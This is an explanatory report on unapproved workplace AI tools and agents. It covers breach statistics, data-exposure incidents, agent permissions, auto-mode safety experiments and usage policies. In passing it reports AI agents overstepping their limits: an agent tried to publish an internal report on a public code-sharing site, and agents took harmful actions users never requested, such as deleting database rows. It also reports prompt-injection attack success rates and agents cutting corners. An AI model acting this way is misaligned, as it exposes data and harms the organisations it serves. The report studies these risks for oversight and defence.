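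Even the corrected gap doesn't measure how much shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach, because IBM's study analyses each factor separately and does not establish causes. American breaches cost an average of $11.5 million, more than twice the global figure. If the American share of breaches with shadow AI were roughly ten percentage points higher than the American share of other breaches, that alone would produce a gap of about $0.7 million. Larger companies might also have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

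Emerging Europe notes that the researchers did not choose their sample at random, so they can't calculate a margin of error, and that they believe the sample favours organisations with mature security programmes. They extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether unsanctioned AI makes a breach more likely.

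The rise from 20% to 43% is more striking than the cost, but IBM studied different organisations each year. Companies may also have got better at noticing shadow AI, though not by auditing more, since the share that regularly checked for it fell from 34% to 29%.

### An uploaded spreadsheet

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian government agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT. The agency was helping people whose homes had flooded, through a programme that offered to buy flood-prone homes, help rebuild them or make them more resilient (iTnews, *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*).

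The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* describes a spreadsheet uploaded to a tool the agency had not authorised. The spreadsheet had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows, with information about 2,031 people. It included names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information, but no passport, driving licence or tax file numbers.

iTnews reported that the NSW Reconstruction Authority disclosed the upload more than six months after it happened and estimated that it affected up to 3,000 people. The agency's first public notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, said there was no evidence that the data had become public but that the agency could not rule it out. Outside forensic analysts established the final number. With a managed account, an administrator could probably have opened the conversation and looked at the file, if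 the agency had retained it.

The agency has since found no evidence that the data is available online or that a third party has accessed it. It evidently doesn't count OpenAI, which received the file, as a third party. The incident still did some harm. More than 2,000 people who had already been through a flood learned that their details had been disclosed, and the agency had to pay for an investigation, support services and an independent review.

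The agency now blocks uploads of personal information to AI tools. It has also limited manual downloads from core systems, such as the one that manages its grants. The download limits may do more good, because an employee who can't export 12,000 rows can't upload them to an AI tool, send them by private email or copy them to a memory stick.

### A standing connection

The New South Wales employee gave ChatGPT a copy of one file. An employee can also connect an AI tool to a work account, which lets the tool fetch whatever the account can reach. These connections usually use OAuth, a system in which the employee approves a list of permissions and the tool receives a token. Anyone who holds the token can use those permissions without knowing the employee's password.

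In 2026, an attacker appears to have used a stolen token of this kind to break into Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and applications. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to a compromise of Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then moved into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read and decrypted environment variables belonging to a limited number of customers, who had not marked them as sensitive. These are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often contain passwords or API keys.

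According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for Context.ai's consumer office product with a Vercel work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. The product let AI agents act in a user's other applications. Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access without an administrator's approval. Context.ai had detected an intrusion into its own systems in March and shut the product down, but by then the attacker had probably already taken the tokens.

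Each company has a reason to stress the other's part in this, but their accounts are consistent. Neither company says whether Vercel had approved the tool, so their accounts don't establish that the use was unsanctioned. Settings that permit a connection don't show that anyone decided to approve it. The case still shows how differently the two kinds of exposure work.

| | Pasting or uploading data | Granting standing access |
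| --- | --- | --- |
| What the tool can obtain | The text or file that the employee sent | Everything the permissions cover, including documents created later |
| When exposure ends | When the provider deletes its copies | When somebody revokes the access, although copies may remain |
| What an attacker gains from a breach of the tool | Stored conversations and files | A way into the employer's own systems |
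| Where the employer can look for it | Web traffic and data loss prevention logs | The list of connected applications in the work account |

The violation counts can miss the kind of access shown in the last row. When a connected tool reads a document from Google Workspace, the data can travel from Google's servers to the tool's servers without passing through the employee's laptop, so software that inspects what the laptop sends would record nothing. The 223 violations a month therefore measure mainly what employees themselves send, and an organisation with few violations could still have several tools with access to everything.

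Standing access is easier to find than pasted text in one respect, because the account has a list of connected applications. Firms have no such list of the client reports their staff have pasted into private chatbots. Vercel, for example, published the identifier of Context.ai's application and urged other administrators to look for it, since the compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

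### What privacy evaluations test

Developers and outside researchers test how models handle private information. In a memorisation test, they give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it reproduces the rest. In a refusal test, they ask for something like a private person's home address and count how often the model supplies it.

Both kinds of test measure what a model does with data, not whether the data should have reached it. Even if the consultant's model had perfect scores on both, the client's report would still be in a private account, under terms the client never saw.

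It isn't obvious what a better-behaved model would do here. Summarising the report is the right response if the client has agreed to it, but the text looks the same either way. A model could detect the word "confidential" on the cover and warn the consultant, which might prevent the next upload, but the developer would already have received this report. Only a check before the upload, such as the employer's software or the consultant's own judgement, can prevent the exposure.

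Memorisation tests are relevant to one part of the risk, which is that a developer trains on the report and a later model repeats it to a stranger. Models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in their training data, so they are less likely to memorise a single client report than a famous novel. They would be more likely to memorise a contract template or block of internal code that hundreds of employees paste. Outside testers can't easily check for such material because they don't have the documents. The developer has them, but may not know which are confidential.

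OpenAI's data exfiltration test for agents, described earlier, is closer to an employer's concerns, but it still assumes the agent should have the access it has. A perfect score would probably not have protected Vercel, because an attacker with a stolen token can use it without prompting a model.

OpenAI's deployment simulation leaves out attached files such as the consultant's report and the New South Wales spreadsheet, yet OpenAI may use files from consumer accounts to improve its models. An attached report can therefore help train a new model but is left out of the forecast of how often that model will invent figures when it summarises reports. Including attachments would improve the forecast but would not show how much confidential data they contain.

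## How much freedom unapproved agents are given

A chatbot that receives a confidential report can expose it, but an agent can also email it to the wrong client, overwrite the original or delete the folder. The risk depends partly on the model, which developers test, and partly on how much freedom the agent has. An IT department usually decides how much freedom to give an approved agent, while employees decide this for the unapproved agents they set up themselves.

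### Four parts of an agent's freedom

An auditor could measure four parts of an agent's autonomy separately: what it can reach, which actions need approval, how long it runs, and who can stop it. Suppose the consultant from the earlier example wants an agent that finds reports on the firm's shared drive, summarises them and emails the summaries to clients. The table compares a careful IT department's version with one the consultant installs alone.

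| | The IT department sets it up | The consultant sets it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it can reach | One project's folder, through a restricted account | Everything the consultant's own account can open |
| Which actions need approval | Those that administrators have listed, in settings users can't loosen | Whatever the consultant chooses, possibly none |
| How long it runs | Up to a fixed limit on time or spending | Until it finishes or the consultant remembers it |
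| Who can stop it | The consultant or an administrator | The consultant, or an administrator who has managed to find it |

Many IT departments are less careful than this. But even with good intentions, the consultant couldn't build the IT department's version, because ordinary employees usually can't create restricted accounts or lock settings.

An agent can normally access whatever its user can. Canale and Soulis quote a warning in the Model Context Protocol documentation that a local MCP server "runs with your user account permissions". The consultant's agent can therefore open every client folder the consultant can, though it needs only one. A system administrator's agent could access far more, and an infrastructure leader told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that administrators "can install anything". Agents also increasingly use their access to change things. Canale and Soulis cite an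 analysis of 177,000 agent tools in which "action" tools, which alter something instead of only reading it, rose from 27% to 65% of use in little more than a year.

Browser extensions give some idea of how much access people grant when nobody reviews the request. In the LayerX data that Akamai published, 73% of AI extensions requested high or critical permissions. About 18% of AI extensions, compared with 7% of all extensions, requested access to cookies, which often keep a user logged in to other sites. Between 10% and 18% of users had an AI extension, depending on company size. Many of these extensions probably just summarise or translate pages, so the figures can't be used to count agents.

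Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules for tools, commands, file paths and web domains, and a company can manage them centrally. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which describes these rules, existing systems mostly express permissions in such technical units. The paper tests rules about everyday consequences, such as spending, sending and deleting. A consultant who wants the agent never to write to anyone outside the firm may not know which tool or domain to block. Rules attached to the firm's accounts also don't apply to people who use their own. According to Sonar's *Shadow AI is already writing your code*, 35% of developers reach the ten leading AI tools through personal accounts, though only 17% do so for GitHub Copilot.

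In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has since fallen somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled. These figures cover only Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't know how long the agents that customers build on its API run, because it can't reliably link their separate requests into a session.

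Longer agent runs are riskier because small risks add up. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of 100-action runs that include one should be lower. Anthropic also estimated that 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% had a human involved in some way. All these estimates come from a Claude model's classifications, which were based only on the information visible in each request.

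*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of 30 deployed agents, found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that run autonomously, including IBM's watsonx and the automation tool n8n, had no documented stop option. Approved platforms aren't always better, since some enterprise products only let a company stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

A stop button also requires somebody to be watching. Experienced Claude Code users do seem to watch. They approve fewer actions in advance than new users but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. But an interruption comes from inside the product, which doesn't always work. In the failures that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses, users who regained control generally did so from outside the product, when police entered an apartment, someone used a second device, or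 an administrator intervened. The consultant can't ask an administrator for help without admitting that the agent exists. An administrator who notices odd emails going out at night first has to find out what is sending them.

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done, either. The same paper points out that an action can be undone only if it preserved what is needed to reverse it. A shared drive with version history may let the firm restore a deleted report, but nobody can recall an email once the client has read it.

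### How many unapproved agents there are

Two sets of findings from 2026 appear to contradict each other. None of the leaders in the Australian study reported unapproved agents. One told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues "It's just chat", and another said of agent platforms that "we're not seeing any of that at all". Then in June the software security company Snyk published the results of a scan, *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026). It found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed, and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments.

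Both can be true, because an MCP server is not an agent, and a developer can install one and never use it. The employer may also have approved the server, and Snyk didn't separate approved servers from unapproved ones. Canale and Soulis write that Snyk found MCP servers outside the central inventory, but Snyk's summary says only that they "may be" outside it.

The two sources also cover different people. Snyk scanned developers' machines, and its sample includes early adopters of its own product for securing agents. Infrastructure operators employ relatively few developers. If a water company had 1,000 staff, including 20 developers, and half of those developers had MCP servers on their machines, that would be 1% of employees.

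Leaders may not know about all the unapproved AI use in their organizations. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that their study may under-represent what happens on the front line. One leader said developers had installed tools or started up models before asking for approval, and managers tend to learn of such things late.

Finding no unapproved agents among 27 organisations wouldn't mean that comparable organisations had none, even if leaders were perfectly informed. If 10.5% of comparable organisations had such agents, a random sample of 27 would include none of those organisations about 5% of the time. If leaders knew about the agents in only one in three affected organisations, the true share could be about 31% with the same chance of finding no cases. The sample wasn't random, so these figures only illustrate how little can be ruled out when no cases are found.

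More recent measurements show agents spreading on work machines. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) uses data from the security company's customers up to June 2026. The share of developers using AI coding assistants rose from 49.5% in December to 60.5% in May, then fell to 55.5% in June. From January to June, the number of people using three desktop applications that can read local files and carry out actions grew by 43%. All of the net growth came from Claude Desktop, whose users increased more than thirteenfold, while the ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot applications lost users. The growth rates imply that Claude Desktop's share of the three products' users rose from less than a tenth to more than half.

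Cyberhaven doesn't report which of these programs employers had approved. The growth would include use at a firm that bought Claude for all its staff in March as well as use by an employee with a private subscription.

Other evidence is weaker. Gibson (2026), in *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis*, reports a survey by the data protection company Veeam in which 70% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said automated AI workflows touched sensitive data without full oversight. That figure would include approved workflows with patchy logs. In an older SecurityBrief UK article, Token Security, which sells a way to find the personal agent Clawdbot on company computers, warns that employees may not understand the risk of giving an agent full system access. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many employees have given an agent that access.

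If 55.5% of developers use coding assistants, and between 17% and 35% of those use a personal account, then roughly 9% to 19% of all developers run a coding assistant on an account their employer doesn't manage. This estimate is rough and combines two vendors' samples. Some of those developers surely have permission, and some use the assistant only to complete lines of code, which hardly makes it an agent. There seems to be no published figure that would allow even a rough estimate for other office staff.

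### What people approve, and what an automated check blocks

Permission prompts are supposed to keep a person in charge of what an agent does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Many users have also set their agents to ask for permission less often. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. People seem to grow more permissive with experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%.

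A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of an agent's requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. To measure how well people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt didn't run anything dangerous.

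The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

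Anthropic's figures also show that a person would add little to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Both caught another 137, and both missed 110. If a tester had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. People may well look harder at a command that could delete their company's customer database. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, or about 41%, they would still catch fewer than half as many as auto mode did.

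Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis, and a model graded the harm. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

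This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have a higher rate of serious harm per session. Auto mode sessions may also involve more work, so a per-session comparison could understate auto mode's advantage per action.

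Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read (prompt injection). Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed and no extra safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models themselves provided most of the protection. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.8% of the time when Codex reviewed actions automatically and 19% of the time when it had full access. An employee who turns off the checks therefore gives up far more protection with some models than with others. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

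In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work, but wants more independent confirmation of the results. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any version of it could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like a normal step in running tests. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm than check each action.

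### The change of default

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve actions. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual plans and on Team, a plan for workplaces. People who had already chosen another default kept it. Enterprise customers and API users had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month.

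The change of default took longer than planned. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organisations, so at least some of those organisations evidently still had the old default. Administrators can also make auto mode the default or turn it off entirely. Garner Health used these settings to make it the default for all of its 550 employees.

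An unapproved agent can therefore have better default protection than an approved one. Since 14 August, new sessions on a private Pro plan have used the automated check unless the developer had already chosen another setting. A colleague on the firm's Enterprise plan may still have been clicking through prompts in October. But the firm can lock the colleague's setting, while the developer on the private plan can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut.

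Most actions in a new session now go ahead without a person looking at them, for longer stretches at a time, so an evaluation that assumes somebody approves each step no longer describes the product's normal use. This is arguably a loss of human control, but in Anthropic's tests the same change led to fewer harmful actions. For accidents, that reduction seems more important than the lost approval, which was already a weak safeguard. Even before August, a developer who relied on human approval would have overestimated its protection.

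Auto mode as the default would still catch more dangerous commands than universal manual approval unless about 85% or more of users turned it off and bypassed all checks. This estimate uses the rates from the experiment and assumes that dangerous commands are spread evenly across users.

Auto mode is less useful for enforcing an employer's own rules. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this. It would be less reliable if an employee asked the agent to copy the firm's code into the employee's own private repository, because the destination is private and the user requested the copy. Whether that is allowed depends on the firm's rules. An administrator can add actions that auto mode must always refuse, but only for agents that the firm manages.

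None of the Claude Code data separate approved from unapproved use. The 25% of sessions that start with checks bypassed could include many run by engineers whose employers gave them an isolated machine for that purpose. Employees with unapproved agents might be more permissive than average because nobody is supervising them, or more careful because they would have to explain any damage.

### A simulation built on OpenAI's own staff

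An agent's actions are harder to forecast than a chatbot's next answer. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues write that rebuilding those files and services exactly as they were may be impossible, but that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

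Their solution was to have another model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 past trajectories, or records of an agent's work, from OpenAI employees who used Codex. These came from a random sample of the traffic for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original work, GPT-5.5 took over for the simulated continuation, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 made up the tools' responses. To keep these responses realistic, the researchers gave the simulator:

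- the original trajectory, so that it could give the same answer to the same request
- a copy of the code from the right moment, in which it could run commands safely
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The researchers then showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier work, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real data.

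This is good evidence that a developer can simulate agents realistically when it has detailed records of their environments. OpenAI has those records for its own staff, but it normally wouldn't have them for an agent an accountant has connected to a payroll system through a home-made MCP server. The developer may see the requests the agent sends to the model, but it can't copy the payroll system or find out what would have happened if the agent had changed a different row.

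The misbehaviour rates are even less likely to carry over than the method. OpenAI's employees write software in a shared codebase, using an agent their employer makes. An unapproved office agent may have easier tasks, which would make the model less likely to cut corners. It may also have access to live email and customer records, where each fault would do more damage. The number of faults per 100,000 responses could therefore be lower than in OpenAI's data while the expected harm is higher. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of robustness to major changes in what a model can do with its tools. Each new MCP server is a small change of this kind, and the developer doesn't control when it happens.

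### When agent-made tools create more tools

An agent's work can continue after the session ends. If the consultant's agent writes a script that checks the shared drive every morning, the script keeps running even if the consultant closes the chat window and forgets about it. If the script calls a model and can write more scripts, the number of unapproved tools can grow without anyone deciding to add one.

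The growth model that Canale and Soulis published in November 2026, mentioned earlier, describes this process. If X is the number of unapproved artefacts and A the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, then from one month to the next,

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(this month) + ρ × A

Each of the A agent users creates ρ artefacts a month. As before, δ is the share of artefacts retired each month, φ is the share of artefacts that are agentic, and σ is the number of new artefacts that each agentic one creates a month. The stock of artefacts levels off at ρA ÷ (δ − σφ) if σφ is below δ, and grows exponentially if σφ is above δ.

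In their illustration, ρ is 0.5, so each agent user creates one artefact every two months. If δ is 0.15 and the stock settles at ten artefacts per employee, then 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − σφ) = 10, so σφ is 0.10. For example, a fifth of artefacts could be agentic, with each creating a new one every two months. If δ is 0.05 instead and σφ is still 0.10, the stock grows by 5% a month on top of what employees add, which doubles it about every 14 months.

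The table works through their numbers, starting from zero artefacts and using their assumption about how quickly employees adopt agents.

| Months since the start | Artefacts per employee if the firm retires 5% a month | Artefacts per employee if it retires 15% a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 36 | 28 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 112 | 9.1 |

After a year the two firms look much alike, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the extra effort wasn't worth it. The difference becomes obvious only later, and it would take even longer to notice near the threshold. With δ at 0.05, a firm with σφ at 0.04 would have about 11 artefacts per employee after three years, and one with σφ at 0.06 would have about 15, although only the first is heading for a plateau.

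Self-reproducing tools contribute less to the plateau of ten than it may seem. A firm with no reproduction that retires 5% of its artefacts a month would also reach 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 per employee. In the illustration, the higher retirement rate exactly cancels the reproduction. The plateau is ten times the level of ordinary shadow IT because people with agents make tools so much faster than people without agents acquire them.

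The illustration also assumes that every employee eventually uses an unapproved agent, far more than any survey suggests. If only one in ten did, the plateau would be one artefact per employee. Growth above the threshold would still be exponential, because the condition σφ > δ doesn't depend on the number of users, but it would start from a much smaller base.

Canale and Soulis chose all these values to show how the model behaves, and no one has measured the key rate, σ. There is evidence that agents increasingly take actions and that developers install many MCP servers, but neither shows that the tools agents leave behind make other tools. A real firm would also face limits that the model omits, such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful things to automate. The model counts a forgotten script that renames photographs the same as an agent with access to the payroll, so even a measured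 growth rate would need to be combined with a record of what the artefacts can access.

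## Who checks high-stakes work when no employer approved the tool

An automated check can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it can't tell whether a court report or a decision about someone's benefits is right. For work like that, developers' usage policies require a person to review the model's output before it affects anyone's health, money or legal rights. An employee with a private account has accepted those terms, but their employer usually isn't organising the review.

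### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in areas such as medicine, law, credit, insurance, housing, employment and essential government services. The rule covers decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. OpenAI doesn't specify who must do the reviewing, or how thoroughly. Under a separate rule, anyone who builds or offers an AI tool that gives other people advice requiring a licence must involve a licensed professional.

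The rule on licensed advice used to be broader. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier version, which barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a professional was involved. An unqualified employee who used ChatGPT to advise a customer on a legal dispute would probably have broken that rule. The current version doesn't cover this employee, who hasn't built or offered a tool. Only the general rule on human review applies, and the employee arguably satisfies it by reading the answer before sending it.

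The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, lists eleven areas in which a recommendation about an individual counts as high-risk. They include diagnosis and treatment, advice on a specific legal matter, personal investment and tax advice, hiring and performance reviews, and the outcome of civil or administrative cases. Before anyone relies or acts on such a recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one. The user must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the advice or decision.

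These duties don't apply to general information, or to internal drafts, research and summaries that are not the final recommendation. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must review the result? | A human | A qualified person who can change it |
| Must the user tell the person affected? | No general rule | Yes, for high-risk recommendations |
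| Whom do the duties bind? | Anyone who uses OpenAI's services | Anyone who uses Anthropic's products for a high-risk recommendation |
| Do they cover a company's internal use? | Yes, if it automates a high-stakes action, such as dismissing someone | Yes, if it leads to a decision about a person, but internal drafts are exempt |

Anthropic's entries in the last two rows have changed considerably. An older version of its policy put the duties on business customers that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. Its 2025 *Usage policy update* clarified that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing output. A manager who privately asked Claude to rank a team for redundancy would probably have fallen outside both versions. The current policy makes that manager personally responsible for getting a qualified review and telling the team about the AI.

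Neither developer makes an employer's approval a general condition of use, but two of Anthropic's prohibitions come close. One bans submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", and the other bans misusing confidential or proprietary data. If the consultant from the earlier example pasted the client's report into Claude and passed off the summary as their own work, they could be breaking Anthropic's rules as well as the firm's.

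Anthropic monitors for violations and can suspend accounts. This works better when the violation is visible in the conversation, as with a request for malware. Review and disclosure happen after the text has left the product, so Anthropic normally can't observe whether a doctor read the answer carefully or a patient was told that AI was used.

### Developer, business and user

These policies fit a design with three layers. The developer trains the model and sets limits for everyone, a business configures it for a particular job, and a user gives it a case. For example, an insurer can instruct the model never to tell a customer that a claim has failed. The insurer can also send every draft to a claims handler with the authority to overrule it, and keep both the draft and the final letter. The developer knows the model's faults, the insurer knows its own procedures and insurance law, and the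 user knows the claim.

An employee who handles the same claim through a private account bypasses the insurer's layer.

| | Tool configured by the employer | Private account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The employer's rules for this kind of work | The developer's general instructions, plus whatever the employee types |
| Reviewer | A trained person who knows that AI wrote the draft | The employee, and perhaps a manager who doesn't know |
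| Record | Prompts and answers that the employer can retrieve | A chat history in the employee's account |
| Correction | One change to the instructions fixes a fault for all staff | Each employee has to discover the fault |

APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* records changes to the Australian federal department's public statement on AI. According to this record, the department names the tools its staff use, requires training, plans a register of uses and commits to having a person check every AI output before anyone acts on it. Most of the government's requirements were still "in development" there in early 2026, and the commitment doesn't prove that anyone does the checks. But with a policy like this from an employer, an auditor would at least know which tools to examine and whom to ask.

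An employer that approves an AI tool can also provide instructions for difficult cases and a trained reviewer. A firm that gives its staff Copilot and does nothing else may get a log, but it will have neither of these.

### A court report in Victoria

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report about a young child. The child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already ordered the child's temporary removal and needed the report to help decide on longer-term protection. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), later investigated.

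OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes a report that contradicted itself. One passage recorded that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, and a later one listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as evidence that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys". The report also called the parents' behaviour "alleged misconduct" and praised their care. Some sentences made no sense. Overall, the text made the child's situation sound safer than it was.

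Two people could have caught this before the court received the report. The worker later told the department that they had checked and edited what ChatGPT wrote. The team manager reviewed the report and approved it. About a week after it went to the court, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read it, noticed the odd language and the inadequate risk assessment, and suspected ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. According to OVIC, the errors did not change any decision about the child.

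The department's logs showed who had opened the ChatGPT website, but not what they entered or what came back. The worker, who has since resigned, admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Colleagues indicated that the worker had entered clients' names when showing them how to use ChatGPT. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had disclosed names and other sensitive details about the child, the parents and a carer to OpenAI. It reasoned in part that someone using ChatGPT to save time was unlikely to have removed every name and then put them all back.

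The team had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, so the department reviewed all 796 cases that the work unit had handled over a year. It found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. The true number could be higher or lower, because reviewers relied on clues such as sophisticated language, excessive praise and American spelling. They sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally weak practice, and they would have missed a well-edited draft. The department judged that none of the 100 cases was as serious as the first, and OVIC agreed after reading documents from nine of them.

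OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The department had pointed to its acceptable use policy, its online privacy training and three briefings that mentioned generative AI. Only managers and leaders had attended the briefings. In September 2024, OVIC ordered the department to:

1. tell child protection staff not to use external AI text tools in their official duties
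2. block 15 named tools for those staff, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini
3. scan regularly for similar new tools, so that it could block them too
4. prevent the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot
5. notify OVIC as it completed each of these steps
6. report on how well the measures worked, four times in two years

The department had to have the blocks in place by 5 November 2024 and keep them until 5 November 2026. The list even included Copilot, the kind of tool an employer would normally offer instead of ChatGPT. OVIC considered the risk in child protection too great to manage with policy and guidance alone, but it allowed the department to apply for changes if the technology or the department's controls improved.

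The department accepted that it had breached the privacy principles but called the case an isolated incident. It also argued that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work, but OVIC replied that it had found staff doing so.

Little has been published about the case since then. In October 2024, a member of the state parliament asked whether the department had identified every document that might contain AI text. The minister answered that the department was implementing OVIC's requirements, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Questions without notice and ministers statements* (2024). The entry on the case in OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) repeats the findings without giving results from the department's progress reports. In August 2026, OVIC's web page on the case still listed no follow-up. The order to block the tools has expired, and none of these documents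 shows whether the blocks worked.

The Information Commissioner testified that OVIC now makes more use of preliminary inquiries, which let it improve an agency's practices without a formal investigation (Parliament of Victoria, *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25*, 2026). This may fix problems sooner, but it will probably lead to fewer public accounts as detailed as this one. OVIC's guidance to agencies is simpler than the order. According to the law firm Maddocks, OVIC tells them to keep personal information out of publicly available AI tools.

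### Clinicians and government staff

The most direct recent evidence on health care is a January 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to hospitals. The company asked more than 500 people at American hospitals and health systems about AI tools their organisation had not authorised. About 40% had encountered such tools at work, nearly a fifth had used one, and about one in ten had used one for direct patient care. The sample included administrators as well as clinicians. The 40% figure is a poor guide to the number of users, since twenty colleagues may all have noticed the same doctor. The one in ten who used a tool for direct patient care amount to only about 50 people, and the survey did not establish what they asked the tools or who checked the answers.

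Surveys that cover only doctors tend to ask about AI use in general. The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners reported in December 2025 that 28% of the 2,108 family doctors they surveyed used AI tools at work. This isn't a rate of unsanctioned use, because many British family doctors are partners in their own practices and may approve the tools themselves.

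Between July and December 2023, nearly 900 of the Victorian department's roughly 7,000 employees, or almost 13%, opened the ChatGPT website on a work device, according to its logs. In April 2024, the department's chief information officer emailed these employees to ask for examples of how they used AI constructively and safely. Ten replied, and their examples included translation, essay writing and an Outlook macro. The department still knew very little about what its staff were doing, because few had replied, the logs missed private phones, and opening the website doesn't mean using it on a case.

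None of these figures measures harm. In the child protection case, OVIC established that a court received inaccurate information about a child's safety and that an outside company received a family's details. The parents and the carer said they felt anxious or overwhelmed when they found out. OVIC did not find that the child was placed in greater danger. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues observed no major incidents at the infrastructure operators they studied.

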